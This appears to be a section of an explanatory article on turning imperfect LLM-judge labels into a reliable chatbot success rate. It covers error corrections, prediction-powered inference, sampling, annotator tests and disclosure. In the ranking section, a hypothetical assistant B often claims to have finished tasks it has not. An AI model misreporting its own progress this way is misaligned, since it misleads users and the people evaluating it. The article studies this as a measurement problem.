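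Privacy may be the strongest argument for replacing annotators with language models. People tell chatbots about their health, their jobs and their relationships, and many would not want a stranger to read those conversations. In Chatterji and colleagues' study, software removed personal details from the messages, models labeled them, and the researchers saw only the labels. They also left out users who had opted out of sharing messages for training.

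Keeping researchers from reading users' messages protects privacy, but it also makes the labels harder to validate. No researcher could read the ChatGPT messages, so Chatterji and colleagues had to test their classifiers on WildChat instead. WildChat users had agreed to publish their conversations and may have behaved differently as a result.

Asking users to label their own conversations avoids this difficulty, since they already know what the conversations contain. A company could ask a random sample of users whether they got what they came for, and software could compare their answers with the model's labels without showing anyone a transcript. The money saved on annotators could pay for this, and the answers could help correct the success rate.

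## Turning imperfect labels into a success rate

A company can ask a random sample of users whether they got what they came for, and use a language model to label many more conversations. It can then combine the users' few trustworthy labels with the model's labels into one success rate, as an invented example shows.

An assistant has had 10,000 conversations, and 7,000 of them met the user's goal. The company doesn't know that the success rate is 70% and wants to estimate it. An LLM judge labels every conversation. It passes 92% of the real successes but also 50% of the real failures, perhaps because many failed conversations end politely.

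| | Judge: success | Judge: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real success** | 6,440 | 560 | 7,000 |
| **Real failure** | 1,500 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| **Total** | 7,940 | 2,060 | 10,000 |

The judge's labels give a success rate of 79.4%, which is 9.4 points too high. The usual 95% confidence interval, 78.6% to 80.2%, is narrow but excludes the true rate of 70%.

The company also has trusted labels for a random sample of 400 of the 10,000 conversations. Ideally, the user supplied the goal for each one and a competent checker judged the result. The sample has 280 successes and 120 failures. For now, we assume that these labels are correct and that the sample is representative of all 10,000.

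### Working back from the judge's error rates

Epidemiologists face the same problem when a medical test misses some infections and reports others that aren't there. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain the standard correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. Let θ be the true success rate, p the share of conversations the judge passes, s the share of real successes it passes, and f the share of real failures it passes. Everything the judge passes is either a real success or a real failure, so

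p = sθ + f(1 − θ) = f + (s − f)θ

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

The company gets p from the judge's labels and estimates s and f by checking the judge against the 400 trusted labels. In the example, θ = (0.794 − 0.50) / (0.92 − 0.50) = 0.294 / 0.42 = 0.70.

The quantity s − f, known as Youden's J, measures how well the judge separates successes from failures. Here it is 0.42, so a rise of 10 points in the true success rate raises the judge's figure by only 4.2 points. If the assistant improved from 70% to 80%, the judge's figure would rise from 79.4% to 83.6%. Raw judge scores can therefore overstate the starting level and leave out most of an improvement.

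If J is zero, the judge passes successes and failures equally often, and no formula can recover the true rate. The correction can also give impossible answers, such as a success rate of −12% if this judge had passed only 45% of conversations. That would mean the estimates of s and f were badly off or came from a different kind of conversation.

The correction removes the bias, but it magnifies chance errors because it divides by J. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the truth that comes from the luck of sampling. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give its square for this correction as

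[p(1 − p)/N + θ²s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²f(1 − f)/m₀] / (s − f)²

where N is the number of conversations that only the judge labelled (9,600), and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of trusted successes and failures (280 and 120). The result is (0.000017 + 0.000129 + 0.000188) / 0.176, or 0.00189, and its square root is 0.043. The standard error is therefore about 4.3 points.

The company could ignore the judge and report that 280 of the 400 trusted conversations succeeded. The standard error would be √(0.7 × 0.3 / 400), or 2.29 percentage points. The corrected estimate's standard error is nearly twice as large, despite the judge's 9,600 extra labels, because the correction uses the trusted sample only to measure the judge's mistakes and ignores how many of the sample's conversations succeeded.

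A medical example from Edwards and colleagues shows how large this uncertainty can be. In a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, 5.3% tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, largely because the test's false-positive rate was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

This correction is worth using only if the judge is accurate enough. By Lee and colleagues' formula, when the success rate is 70%, a judge that is equally accurate on successes and failures must be right about 87% of the time to beat the trusted labels alone. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two replies is better, and none reached the required level, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had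 eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. Even under ideal conditions, only 6 of the 56 pairings would have reduced the number of human labels needed, and none did on questions with images.

An accurate judge did not always reduce the number of human labels needed when most of the answers were correct. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but correcting its verdicts would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly.

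### Using the judge to adjust the trusted sample

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that uses both kinds of information in the trusted sample. It starts with the judge's average on the conversations without trusted labels, then adds the average difference between the trusted label and the judge's label on the others:

estimate = judge's average + average of (trusted label − judge's label)

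In the 400 trusted conversations, the judge wrongly passes 60 failures and wrongly fails about 22 successes. It therefore overcounts successes by about 38, or 9.4% of 400, so the estimated success rate is 79.4% − 9.4% = 70%.

The standard error depends on how much the judge's mistakes vary. The judge's label is one too high in 15% of conversations and one too low in 5.6%, so the variance of the difference is 0.15 + 0.056 − 0.094², or 0.197. The judge's own labels have a variance of 0.794 × 0.206, or 0.164. The standard error is

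√(0.197/400 + 0.164/9,600) = 0.0226

or 2.26 points, hardly better than the 2.29 points from the trusted labels alone. With a worse judge the method does harm. If the judge passed 70% of failures, the standard error would be 2.49 points.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by choosing how much weight to give the judge. For a success rate, the tuned estimate is

estimate = trusted average + λ × (judge's average elsewhere − judge's average on the trusted sample)

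Suppose that by luck 72% of the trusted conversations were successes. The judge would probably pass about 80.2% of the trusted conversations, compared with 79.4% of the others. The difference is a sign that the sample was unusually successful, so the formula lowers the estimate. But the judge's mistakes also make its average on 400 conversations vary, and a large λ brings that variation into the estimate too.

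*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives the best weight as roughly θ(1 − θ)J / [p(1 − p)]. Here the weight is 0.21 × 0.42 / 0.164 = 0.54, or 0.52 after allowing for the limited number of conversations. The variance per trusted label falls from 0.210 to 0.164, so the standard error is √(0.164/400), or 2.03 points. Fiedler also shows that a weight of 1/J turns the formula into the Rogan-Gladen correction, so all four estimates fit on one scale.

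| Estimate | Weight on the judge (λ) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted labels alone | 0 | 2.29 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.52 | 2.03 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1 | 2.26 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 2.38 | 4.35 points |

With the tuned version, the company could report a success rate of 70% with a 95% interval of about 66% to 74%. To get the same precision without a judge, it would need about 511 trusted labels, 28% more than it has. That saving is useful if labels are expensive, but much smaller than one might expect from 10,000 judge labels. Even with unlimited judge labels, the standard error would fall only to 2.02 points.

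A better judge would help far more. If it passed 10% of failures instead of 50%, the tuned standard error would be 1.42 points, as good as having 2.6 times as many trusted labels. Teaching the judge to recognise failures is therefore likely to be a better use of effort than running the same judge on more conversations.

### Choosing the trusted conversations

The calculations above assume that the company chose the 400 conversations at random. Labeling only the ones that were difficult for the judge could skew the estimate, because their success rate could be quite different from that of the rest.

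The company can safely use the judge's confidence to sort all the conversations into bands, then sample at random within each band and weight the results by band size. Choi and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions, sorted by the model's stated confidence. With 200 human labels, the typical error was 4.56 points when every band got the same number of labels and 2.46 points when larger bands got more. The stated confidence didn't have to be accurate, because people supplied the labels within each band.

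Old trusted labels can also make the estimate wrong. Suppose the 400 labels came from an earlier month, when the success rate was 60%, but the judge still passes 92% of successes and 50% of failures. The judge was 15.2 points too high in that sample, so prediction-powered inference would give 79.4% − 15.2%, or 64.2%, for this month's conversations. The tuned version would give about 62%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 70% because it requires only that s and f be the same in both months, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it. But if users now ask for different things, s and f may also have changed, and a fresh random sample is safer than any of these formulas.

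The company also shouldn't use the same 400 labels to improve the judge's prompt and to measure its errors. A prompt adjusted to fit those conversations will look more accurate on them than on others. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) shows that the method stays valid with a poor judge, but only if the judge's labels don't depend on the trusted data. Setting aside 100 labels for improving the prompt would leave 300 for the estimate and raise the tuned standard error to 2.34 points. The company would then be worse off than with 400 labels and no judge, unless the new prompt was clearly better.

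### How one judge can reverse a ranking

Suppose the company wants to compare this assistant, A, with another, B. B succeeds in only 65% of conversations, but it often says it has finished when it hasn't. The judge passes 92% of B's successes, as it does for A, but also 70% of B's failures. It therefore passes 0.65 × 0.92 + 0.35 × 0.70, or 84.3%, of B's conversations.

| | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
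| True success rate | 70.0% | 65.0% | +5.0 points |
| Judge's raw figure | 79.4% | 84.3% | −4.9 points |
| Both corrected with A's error rates | 70.0% | 81.7% | −11.7 points |
| Each corrected with its own error rates | 70.0% | 65.0% | +5.0 points |

The raw figures put B ahead by 4.9 points, although it is the worse assistant. Correcting both figures with error rates measured on A more than doubles this false lead, because the formula divides the difference by 0.42. Prediction-powered inference with A's sample would subtract 9.4 points from both figures and leave the lead unchanged. To rank the assistants correctly, the company also needs a random sample of trusted labels from B's conversations.

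Fiedler found a reversal of this kind in real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions, and Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower than Qwen. Applying the same Rogan-Gladen correction to both models widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3, which made the wrong ranking look certain. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

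Separate samples didn't fully solve the problem. Applying a separate Rogan-Gladen correction to each model gave an interval from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead, too wide to show which model was better. Tuned prediction-powered inference ranked the models correctly but overestimated Gemma's lead, putting it at 14.9 points. When a judge can barely tell one model's right answers from its wrong ones, it makes sense to collect more trusted labels or make a weaker claim.

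A judge's errors often vary predictably with the model it is judging. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a judge tends to accept a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake, and it can't recognise some answers that are better than its own. Each judge therefore overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. A company that uses last year's model to judge this year's could easily miss an improvement.

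Separate samples remove the bias, but small differences remain hard to detect. With 400 trusted labels for each assistant, the tuned estimate of A's lead has a standard error of about 3.1 points, so the 95% interval would run from about −1 to 11. The company would need nearly 1,200 trusted labels per assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point difference. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for such calculations and warns that planners who treat a model's labels as trusted will collect too few trusted labels.

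### Deciding whether a judge may replace annotators

Some teams want to know whether they can stop using annotators altogether. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test for that decision. It needs at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 items. For success labels it would work as follows:

1. Three annotators and the model label the same 100 conversations.
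2. Set one annotator aside. On each conversation, check how well that annotator and the model each match the other two annotators.
3. Calculate the share of conversations on which the model matched at least as well as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator matched at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus ε, an allowance for the higher cost of human labels.
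5. Repeat this for the other annotators, with an adjustment for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

This avoids the unfair comparison that He and colleagues found in published tests, because it holds the model and the annotator to the same standard. Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four prompting techniques on ten datasets, and at least one combination passed on nine of them. Trying many combinations on each dataset made a pass more likely, so a team should test the particular judge and prompt it plans to use.

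The choice of ε can decide whether a judge passes. Suppose all three annotators agree that 90 of the 100 conversations succeeded and 10 failed, and a useless judge labels every conversation a success. It ties with each annotator on 90 conversations and loses on 10, so the shares are 90% for the judge and 100% for the annotator. If ε is 0.2, the judge needs to be significantly above 80%, and it passes against all three annotators without finding any of the failures. If ε is 0.1, it doesn't pass. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified test for cases where one label dominates, which is probably the one to use for success labels.

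*AltRA-Test* (2026) drops the requirement that the same annotators label every item, which many datasets don't meet. It repeatedly draws a panel of human labels for each item, replaces one of them with the model's label, and checks whether agreement within the mixed panels is nearly as good as within the all-human ones. About 100 items are often enough for the test, and models passed in about half of the real cases tried.

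Both tests measure whether the model labels conversations as annotators would. Verberne's search assessors all tended to miss the same time-dependent queries, and a model that missed them too would have passed easily. Calderon and colleagues also describe a variant that compares the model and the annotators each with a single expert. For success labels, the user could serve as the expert. A team would then learn whether the model matches users' own labels as closely as the annotators do, though both could still be far from them.

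A judge that passes this kind of test can still produce a wrong raw success rate. It can be as good as the average annotator and still count too many failed conversations as successes, so the team needs trusted labels to correct the rate.

### Errors that no formula can remove

All of these corrections move the estimate towards the success rate in the trusted labels. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that human evaluation is the truth. If the people who supplied the labels misunderstood users' goals, the formulas will reproduce their mistake.

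Suppose annotators supply the 400 labels in the running example. They recognise every real success, but they also pass a third of the failures, because those broke a condition the user never mentioned, like the cover letter's word limit. Their labels give a success rate of 80%, which is the true 70% plus the 10% they wrongly passed. Prediction-powered inference and the Rogan-Gladen correction will both give about 80%, however many labels these annotators supply, and the judge's raw 79.4% will look almost perfect. The company could estimate how often annotators pass real failures and correct for that, but only by asking some of the users what they had needed.

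Users who don't reply cause a different problem. Suppose the company invites 1,000 randomly chosen users to label their own conversations, and 400 reply, of whom 320 (80%) report a success. The usual 95% interval is 76% to 84%, but it is calculated as if the 400 were a random sample of all users, when they chose whether to reply. The success rate among everyone invited could be anywhere from 32%, if none of the other 600 succeeded, to 92%, if all of them did. Choi and colleagues derive limits of this kind for any set of missing labels. The replies are compatible with the true rate of 70%, which would mean that 63% of the users who didn't reply succeeded, but the company can't establish that rate from the replies alone.

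Weighting can help when the company knows how the people who didn't reply differ from those who did. In Edwards and colleagues' survey, 19 of 244 participants refused the HIV test. They were younger and better educated on average, so the researchers gave more weight to tested participants who resembled them. This moved the estimate only from 2.4% to 2.5%. A company could give more weight to replies about conversations the judge marked as failures, if users in those conversations replied less often. But weighting can't help if disappointed users reply less often than satisfied users whose conversations look the same to the judge. The only real remedy is to get more of the chosen users to reply, for example with a shorter question, a reminder or a small payment.

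### What a published success rate should disclose

Recent guidance on reporting LLM judges' results covers much of what a reader needs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI evaluators, recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample and checking the grader for bias (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). Fiedler asks researchers to publish the judge's error rates with confidence intervals, and to weaken their claims when J is low or differs between models. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues list 45 questions for people who use language models as judges, including what the scoring criteria miss and whether anyone changed them after trying out the judge (*LLJ Cards*, 2026). NIST, the American standards agency, sought comments until the end of March 2026 on its draft guidance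 about automated tests, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

Most of this guidance was written with tests of models' answers in mind. For conversations with real users, readers also need to know whose idea of the goal the labels reflect. A published success rate should disclose:

- what counted as success, including the treatment of inferred conditions and of goals that changed
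- which conversations the rate covers, and how many the researchers excluded or labelled "cannot tell"
- who supplied the trusted labels, how many there were, how the researchers chose the conversations, and what share of the people they asked replied
- the judge's model version and prompt, and whether anyone used the trusted labels to improve the prompt
- the share of real successes and of real failures that the judge passed, with the number of trusted labels behind each figure
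- the raw and corrected success rates, the method of correction, and a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from the trusted sample
- in a comparison, all of these figures for each assistant separately
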